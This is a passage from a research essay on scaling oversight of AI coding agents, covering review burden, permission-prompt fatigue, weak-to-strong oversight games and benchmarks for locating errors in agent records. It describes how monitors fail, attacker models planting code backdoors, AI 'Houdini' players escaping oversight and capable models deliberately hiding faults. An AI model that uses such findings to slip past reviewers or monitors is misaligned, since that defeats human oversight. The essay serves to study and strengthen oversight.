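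Reviewers also need knowledge that is not in the change itself. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarizes research in which software modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in that module. This is a correlation, but it is worrying for agent work because if an agent writes most of a module, no person may know it well enough to review the next change.

Small changes take longer to review per line than large ones. *DeputyDev* (2025), an evaluation of an AI tool that assists reviewers, attributes this partly to fixed costs, which every review has regardless of size. If F is the fixed cost and each of n lines adds k minutes, review time is F + kn, and the exponent at any given size is:

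a = kn / (F + kn)

Suppose a review takes a fixed 10 minutes plus half a minute per line. Going from 20 lines to 40 then raises the review time from 20 minutes to 30, which gives an exponent of 0.58. Going from 200 lines to 400 raises it from 110 minutes to 210, which gives an exponent of 0.93. A developer who measured the exponent on small changes would therefore underestimate it for large ones, even if reviewers read every line equally carefully.

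### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of what happens when AI increases the amount of code to review. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (those that become part of the company's code) per engineer within a year.

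| Measure | Before | End of the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer grew 2.09 times, and the company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times because it also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

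As a rough estimate from these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold, slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number with no human review grew about ninefold. In the formula for the oversight burden, N tripled, and the company handled most of the increase by having people check a smaller share (q) and by accepting quicker checks.

Pull requests that one company labeled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of the same size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds.

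The 20% is elapsed time, so it includes hours when the pull request was waiting for a busy reviewer. Waiting became a serious problem for careful reviews. Before the volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, the same threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell, largely because more of them skipped careful review.

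The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which they call essentially flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were not disproportionately likely to submit a bug fix after merging AI-authored code.

These measures detect only faults that someone notices and chooses to fix. They miss undiscovered security holes and the kind of poor code quality that METR's maintainers often objected to, because poor quality seldom leads anyone to reverse a change. The company was also an unusually favorable case, with no limit on spending for AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them.

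### Supervising an agent while it runs

Pull request reviewers see finished work, but a person using a coding agent can also supervise it while it works, by approving actions in advance or interrupting when something looks wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people check the work of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It measured the length of turns, which run from a user's message until the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. These figures are the agent's running time, not baseline time.

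As users gained experience, they approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more often. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

More complex work also had less human involvement per action. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Claude sorted the tasks by complexity, and Anthropic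 could not see whether customers reviewed the work later.

Step-by-step review is difficult because agents produce so much material for each instruction. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a typical user message led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Each message from users the analysis rated as experts at their task led to 3,200 words, or 13 minutes of reading, compared with 600 words for novices. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

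People use GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, in a similar way. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 13 million sessions from June 2026, which contained 761 million calls to a language model, or about 59 per session. Users sent few messages, and each one set off a long loop in which the agent alternated between calling the model and using a tool.

Anthropic has also tested whether people notice a dangerous action when an agent asks for permission. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

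At the lower rate, each command would need nearly four independent reviewers to match the catch rate of one reviewer early in a session. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since testers who answered requests carelessly may have reached 50 requests sooner. The testers also weren't risking their own code. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. But Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not lead to safe behavior.

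How often people reject an agent's requests seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. In ordinary use, Claude Code users accept 97% of requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting. A plan is short and covers the decisions that people still mostly make themselves. Reviewing plans may therefore be a better use of limited attention than approving commands, though the agent may still carry out a good plan incorrectly.

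### Less need for checking, or too little time

If agents make fewer mistakes, people can check their work less without missing more faults. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are consistent with the agent needing less help.

People can also check less because there is too much to check. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) found that 84% of the research software engineers it surveyed spent no more than five hours a week on code review. If reviewing takes 18 minutes per hour of baseline time, five hours of review covers about 17 hours of agent work. An engineer running several agents at once could exceed that in less than a day, and would then have to find more time, review faster or leave some of the work unchecked.

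The software company's reviewers seem to have cut back mainly because they lacked time, not because the code needed less attention. If the code had needed less attention, the remaining careful reviews would probably have become faster. They became slower, although developers may also have reserved careful review for the most difficult changes. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers also said that more and larger pull requests tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up.

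Evidence from open-source projects also suggests the work that needs scrutiny does not always get it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with an AI closed without an explicit review. Among these pull requests, those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Reviewers who concentrated on the riskiest work would probably do the opposite, unless the outside contributors were mostly making trivial changes.

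Anthropic's planted commands distinguish between the two explanations more clearly, because the command was equally dangerous early or late in the session. A lower refusal rate later on therefore can't mean that the check had become less necessary. It could still reflect the tester's reasonable guess that after 50 harmless requests, the next one is probably harmless too. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading a request properly takes 18 seconds longer than clicking through it, a person would have to spend five extra hours reading for each dangerous command they encountered. Few people would keep that up, even if one bad command could destroy months of work.

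A company could test which explanation applies to its own reviews by taking a random sample of work that people had approved without comment and giving it to fresh reviewers with plenty of time. If they found few serious faults, and no more in work approved during busy weeks than in quiet ones, the quick approvals would probably have been justified. If missed faults rose with the original reviewers' workload, the company would need more reviewers or less agent work.

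### What these figures imply about the exponent

No study has held reviewers to a fixed level of accuracy and measured how their checking time grows across the range of METR's horizons, from minutes to days. The available data support only crude estimates of the growth exponent over much shorter ranges.

One estimate of the exponent relating review time to pull request size comes from the software company. When developers there adopted AI tools, the average size of their pull requests rose by 0.317 log points (37%), and the average review time rose by 0.111 log points (12%). If the increase in size caused all of the increase in time, the exponent would be 0.111/0.317, or about 0.35, so a pull request twice as large would take 27% longer to review. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.7 implied by the reported significance level for review time, before allowing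 for uncertainty in the size increase.

There are several reasons not to use 0.35 for planning. Review time here is elapsed time, so a ten-minute review after a two-day wait counts as about two days, which is a poor measure of effort. AI-authored pull requests also took longer than others of the same size, so something other than size contributed to the delay. Lines of code are only a rough substitute for task length, particularly if AI writes more lines than a person would for the same job. Reviews also became shallower over the same period, and review time would probably have risen more if reviewers had kept their miss rate constant.

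Anthropic's figures on human involvement give a much higher exponent. People are involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If the most complex tasks take 100 times as many actions as the simplest, they have 77 times as many actions involving a person, which gives an exponent of log(77)/log(100), or about 0.94. The ratio of 100 is an assumption, but a ratio of ten would still give 0.89. This exponent describes how often people are involved, though, and involvement can be as slight as clicking to approve a command.

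After three doublings of the time horizon, checking one of the longest tasks takes about twice as long as before if the exponent is 0.35, and seven times as long if it is 0.94. The lower estimate is probably too low for work that needs reliable checking, because the older code-review studies and the test with planted commands both suggest that people miss more as the work gets longer, and finding those errors would take additional time.

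Researchers could narrow the range by collecting agent work on tasks of one, two, four, eight and 16 hours, planting a known fault in each piece, and recording how long reviewers take to find it. With 20 pieces at each length, the reviews would take about 190 hours, assuming 18 minutes of review per hour of baseline time. If review times for tasks of the same length typically vary by a factor of two, the experiment would determine the exponent to within about 0.14.

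Measuring accuracy would take more work. As with acceptance rates, estimating a catch rate to within about ten percentage points requires about 100 pieces at each length, which here means 930 hours of review. If the researchers recorded when reviewers found each fault, they could estimate how much time reviewers need at each length to catch, say, 80% of the faults. The planted faults would have to resemble agents' real mistakes, and for safety work some would have to be faults a capable model had tried to hide.

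## What happens when weaker models check stronger ones

If people have too little time to review what agents produce, a developer can have the previous generation of models do most of the reviewing. These checkers are less capable than the model that did the work, and they have longer records to review, because developers give longer tasks to more capable models. Checking more of the intermediate models narrows the gap in ability but doesn't shorten the records, which the developer would have to summarize or divide among several checkers.

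A simple formula keeps the two effects apart:

log-odds of catching an error = c − w − d · log2 t

Here c is the checker's skill at finding errors, w is how hard the worker's errors are to find, t is the length of the work, and d is how much harder checking gets each time the length doubles. Game experiments with models of different strength mostly provide evidence about c and w, and studies of error-finding in agent records mostly about c and d.

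### Varying the strength of both sides

Early experiments showed that supervision by weaker models can work to some degree. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model and came close to GPT-3.5. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weak models judge debates between stronger ones. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer, but they were not consistently more accurate than when they answered alone.

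Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to oversee the other, the Houdini. Every model played both roles against many others and received a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in points into a chance of winning:

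P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

In this formula, E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is the Houdini's. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent should win one game in eleven. Separate ratings matter because a more capable model may get better at deceiving faster than it gets better at catching deception, or the reverse.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line and level off once it plays as well as the game allows. A simple counting game showed this pattern. The last column of the table gives their estimate of success when the overseen model is 400 general points above the first overseer.

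| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of general ability | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer through discussion and votes | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden behavior in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
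| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly at all | 9.4% |

These figures are low even though they assume the best number of intermediate steps. Debate looks better only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the estimates from fitted lines and did not run whole chains of oversight.

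The debate results update Kenton's findings by comparing many more judges. Accuracy rose with the judge's capability on three of the four question sets and was nearly flat on the fourth, while the debaters' ability made little difference. So a developer who improves the judge gains some accuracy even if the debaters improve too.

Backdoor Code is the most worrying game for a developer because the attackers' line is steeper than the reviewers'. More capable attackers did better because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Reviewers caught working backdoors about as often whether a stronger or a weaker model wrote them. The attackers' advantage should therefore stop growing once nearly every attempt works. The backdoors were simple enough that people could often see them at a glance, so the results may be a poor guide to sabotage spread over a large codebase.

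### When intermediate steps help

To estimate the result of a chain, Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step, since one failure spoils everything built on it. If both sides' ratings rise one for one with general ability, the chance for n equal steps is:

P = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]^n

G is the total gap in general ability, and A is the advantage the overseer would have over an equally capable opponent. The table applies the formula to a gap of 800 points.

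| Steps | No advantage | Advantage of 400 points | Advantage of 800 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 23% | 85% |

Smaller steps therefore help only if the game gives the overseer an advantage. Otherwise, the overseer has only about an even chance of succeeding at even the smallest step, and each added step is another chance to fail. An overseer with an advantage benefits from dividing the gap into more steps until the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier steps. For an overseer with a very large advantage, Engels and colleagues derive a best step of about 174 points, whatever the total gap.

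This qualifies Clymer's argument for a ladder of doublings, because small steps are not enough unless the checker also has some advantage over a model of its own strength. Having ten three-month systems check one six-month system, as he suggested, would provide that advantage through numbers. If failures are independent, each of the twelve steps also has to succeed 99.1% of the time to give a 90% chance that they all succeed. Failures may not be independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between steps could make errors compound or cancel.

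### Why Elo points do not translate into doublings

A developer who plans in horizon doublings may want to convert 400 Elo points into doublings. The two scales look easy to connect because both use logistic curves. A 400-point difference multiplies the odds of winning by ten. On a horizon curve with a slope of 0.6, multiplying the odds of completing a task by ten takes 3.8 doublings.

The odds of beating an opponent or winning a vote shouldn't be equated with the odds of finishing a task, because they describe different events. Chatbot Arena voters may be rewarding a pleasant style, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, and their votes don't depend on how long a task the model could finish. Any conversion would also differ from game to game, since 400 more general points help a model that plants backdoors a good deal but barely help a debater. Engels and colleagues don't offer a conversion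 from points to task length.

Researchers could skip the conversion by having models with measured time horizons play the oversight games, then fitting the overseer's chance of winning directly to the number of doublings between the two models' horizons. They would need several pairs of models at each gap size to tell whether a one-doubling gap has the same effect on that chance at horizons of two hours as at two days.

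### The same records, different checkers

The games are short, so they can't show how the length of the work affects a checker. To study that, researchers use records of agents' work in which people have marked the mistakes.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models could label each step in the same 1,000 records as correct, neutral or wrong. The records showed five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, doing tasks that included web research and customer service. The best checker, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, agreed with the human labels on 82% of steps. It identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 66% of records. Qwen3-4B scored 56% and 39% on the same two measures.

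The weaker checkers may have found very few errors. A checker that approved every step would still get credit for each error-free run. Since 472 of the 1,000 runs ended in success, its first-error score could be around 40%. Fan and colleagues charted the mistakes of two models in detail. Both tended to call wrong steps correct, and the weaker one did so more often.

On the longest quarter of the records in each set, accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points, while accuracy at labeling steps fell by 4 to 13 points. The most capable checkers generally lost less. These records are still short, averaging between 3 and 16 agent steps depending on the task set and outcome.

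The checkers all saw the same work, so the comparison isolates how much a better checker helps. It does not measure the gap between checker and worker, because the published scores pool the five workers. If GPT-5's mistakes are harder to notice than Qwen3-4B's, the pooled scores would not show it. The records identify the worker, so researchers could split the results by worker and estimate w in the formula above.

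### Accuracy on longer records

*Failure attribution* is the task of finding the step that caused a failed run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created the first large test of it, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by teams of agents. They defined the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. With GPT-4o as the checker, their best method identified that step in only 14% of runs. Accuracy was close to zero in the longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

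Newer models do better on the same material. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found the decisive step in 28% of the runs from Who&When's hand-built system, compared with at most 9% for Zhang's three basic methods. *FALAT* (2026), which searches backward through the dependencies between steps, reached 29%. But this test set has a flaw. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that 26 of the 58 hand-built runs had ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Zhang's length comparison includes these runs.

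Qi and colleagues added 486 failed runs from two other sources. The customer-service runs average 29 steps and the programming runs average 120. Seven models, each prompted with the whole record, did far worse on the programming runs. The two sets differ in subject as well as length, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. However, a separate comparison of short and long records shows a similar decline.

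FeedbackTrace, a test introduced in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), is closer to everyday oversight. It is built from 100 real sessions in which a user objected to a coding agent's decision, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The checking model sees only what happened before the objection. It has to identify the decision that the user should have been asked about and cite the evidence. The score is the share of sessions in which the model cites at least one correct piece of evidence.

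| Test | Shorter records | Longer records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qi and colleagues, existing methods grouped by length | 35–50% | under 15% |
| Qi and colleagues, seven prompted models | 42–53% (about 29 steps) | 7–17% (about 120 steps) |
| FeedbackTrace, average of three models | 67% (about 9,500 tokens) | 42% (about 86,000 tokens) |

Accuracy on the step-finding tests falls partly because longer records have more steps to choose from. A random guess is right about 3.4% of the time in a 29-step record and 0.8% of the time in a 120-step one. The seven models averaged 46% and 14%, which is 13 times better than guessing on the shorter records and 17 times better on the longer ones. The similar improvement over guessing suggests that long records don't simply confuse the models, but developers still need the error found, and the models usually miss it in the longer records.

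A diagnosis that comes close to the decisive step can also be useful. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of it, the accuracy of the method that read the whole record at once rose to 43% on the hand-built runs. Qi and colleagues used the diagnoses as advice for a second attempt at each failed task. Their own method, which was the most accurate at finding the step, raised average success from 78% to 89%, while a plain prompt, which was less accurate, raised it to 87%.

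None of the step-finding scores measures how often a checker would catch a failure. In the tests by Zhang and by Qi, the checker knows that the run failed and only has to say where. A checker overseeing a new model first has to notice that something is wrong, and will sometimes reject good work. A second test by Sun and colleagues, SilentSwap, comes closer to these conditions. They planted five changes in each of 100 software projects, which altered what the software did but passed its existing tests. The average score for locating the changes fell from 0.56 on the smallest third of the inputs to 0.43 on the largest third, which were only about two and a half times as large.

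A more capable model isn't always a better checker of long work. On the 120-step programming runs, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older open model Qwen3-235B each found the decisive step in 15 of 86 cases, and GPT-5.4 found it in nine. The ranking is uncertain with so few cases, but a developer can't assume that a longer time horizon comes with an equal improvement in checking.

### Where errors enter and what a checker could use

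Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs, mostly from Who&When, back to the mistakes that caused them. In the Who&When runs, the median mistake occurred 18% of the way through, and its effects became visible much later. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, such as a web page that contradicted an agent's report. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. They or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan.

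A weaker checker may be able to catch such a mistake, because it has to compare two parts of a record, which may take less ability than doing the task. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, but they did not rerun the agents with such a reviewer. Claude, an AI model, did the labeling, and no human has checked a sample of it. In 59% of the Who&When runs, though, the step Claude labeled as the origin of the failure was within one step of the decisive step labeled by humans.

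If ordinary mistakes usually leave evidence like this, length may limit a checker more than the gap in ability does. That would not hold for mistakes a capable model hides on purpose, since nobody expects those to leave evidence that plainly contradicts them.

A checker can't save effort by reading only the beginning of a run. Qi and colleagues found that the decisive errors in their new records often came in the middle or later, because the agents spent the early steps gathering information. Wang's team looked for the first wrong belief, which can come well before the decisive error, and in most of its runs the agents were trying to answer research questions.

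Long records also contain more false leads. Qi's annotators marked 381 mistakes in 50 failed runs, and longer runs had more of them. The average was nearly eight per run, but only one per run was decisive, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. A checker that reported every mistake would give its human supervisor about eight reports for each one that explained the failure.

Checkers also have to trace failures back through more steps when runs are longer. In Wang's sample, the median distance from origin to visible failure was 5 steps in a system with a median run of 9 steps, and 18 steps in a system with a median run of 33, a little over half the run in both. Together with the rising number of mistakes, this suggests a checking exponent above one, although two systems are weak evidence of a trend.

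Dividing the work among checkers offsets some of this. *TRAIL* (2025) is a collection of agent records with 841 marked errors. On a test portion with 281 of those errors, *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports that a single general-purpose judge located 31%, or 49% when it also had a description of the agent's design. A set of judges that each looked for one kind of problem located 86%. Some of those judges found many errors but also raised many false alarms, so a person would have to sort through their reports.

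Organizing the record also helps, and seems to help most when the record is long. In *CodeTracer* (2026), the full tracing method beat a reduced version by 1.2 points on records of up to 15 steps and by 5.1 points on those over 40. Sun and colleagues grouped the evidence by what the agent was doing, which raised the score on the longest FeedbackTrace sessions by 11 points, to 53%, and recovered a little under half of the loss due to length.

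### A checking horizon

A working horizon is the length of task a model can do. By analogy, a *checking horizon* is the task length, in baseline time, up to which a checker catches a stated share of the errors. This measure is constructed to compare doing tasks with checking them, and none of the studies above reports it. It is meaningful only with a fixed budget for each check and a limit on how much good work the checker rejects. It also applies only to a particular pair of worker and checker, since a checker may find one worker's errors more easily than another's.

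FeedbackTrace provides a rough illustration if record length is used in place of task length. The score fell from 67% to 42% as input length doubled 3.2 times, a loss of 0.32 in log-odds per doubling. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 43,000 tokens. Extended to shorter records, the curve reaches 80% at about 2,000 tokens, but that is far outside the data. A real estimate would require tasks of several lengths with known baseline times, and a score that counts caught errors.

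How much people still have to review depends on how the working horizon compares with the checking horizon. Suppose agents do 1,000 hours of work a week, all on tasks at their 50% working horizon of four hours. They complete 250 tasks and get 125 wrong. The checking model has an 80% checking horizon of four hours, so it rejects 100 of the faulty results and passes the other 25, along with the 125 good ones. The developer will accept undetected errors in at most 5% of all tasks, or 12.5. People therefore have to review half of the 150 results that passed. At 18 minutes of review per hour of baseline time, this takes 90 hours, assuming they catch every error in the results they review.

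The next table shows the same calculation for other horizons, with a slope of 0.6 for the checker's curve. The gap is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the working horizon to the checking horizon.

| Working horizon | Checking horizon | Gap in doublings | Errors the checker catches | Weekly human review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | −1 | 88% | 29 hours |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 0 | 80% | 90 hours |
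| 8 hours | 8 hours | 0 | 80% | 90 hours |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 1 | 69% | 134 hours |
| 32 hours | 16 hours | 1 | 69% | 134 hours |
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 2 | 55% | 170 hours |

Every row with the same gap between the working and checking horizons has the same human burden. Neither horizon alone determines it. The burden could be 90 or 170 hours with a working horizon of eight hours, and 90 or 134 hours with a checking horizon of four hours. Without a checking model, people would need 270 hours.

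This result holds only if the human checking exponent is one and the amount of agent work is constant. With a higher exponent, the burden would grow with task length even if the gap stayed the same.

The gap is usually not the same as the step between generations. If the old model checks the new one, then:

gap = log2(H_new / H_old) + log2(H_old / K_old)

H is a model's working horizon, and K_old is the old model's checking horizon for the new model's work. The first term is the step. The second is the number of doublings by which the old model's checking horizon falls short of its working horizon, and it is negative if the model can check longer work than it can do. METR's data can be used to estimate the first term but not the second.

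The second term changes how much a developer gains from smaller steps. If the old model can check tasks twice as long as those it can do, cutting the step from one doubling to half a doubling reduces the weekly review in the example from 90 hours to 62. If it can only check tasks a quarter as long as those it can do, the same cut reduces the review from 200 hours to 186. In that case, better tools for reading long records would probably help more than additional intermediate models.

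A developer could estimate the second term by having the old model check the new one's work at several lengths and recording which errors it catches. The checking takes no human time, but someone has to know where the errors are to score it. Zhang's three annotators spent 84 hours on 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run. At that rate, 500 runs would take about 230 hours, and longer runs would take more. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) adds that such labels are often ambiguous and can require a lot of expertise. Qi's annotators agreed almost perfectly on the 29-step customer-service runs but noticeably less on the 120-step programming runs.

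Planting errors, as Sun and colleagues did, avoids most of the labeling. But if the planted errors are easier to notice than the new model's own errors, the checking horizon will look longer than it is.
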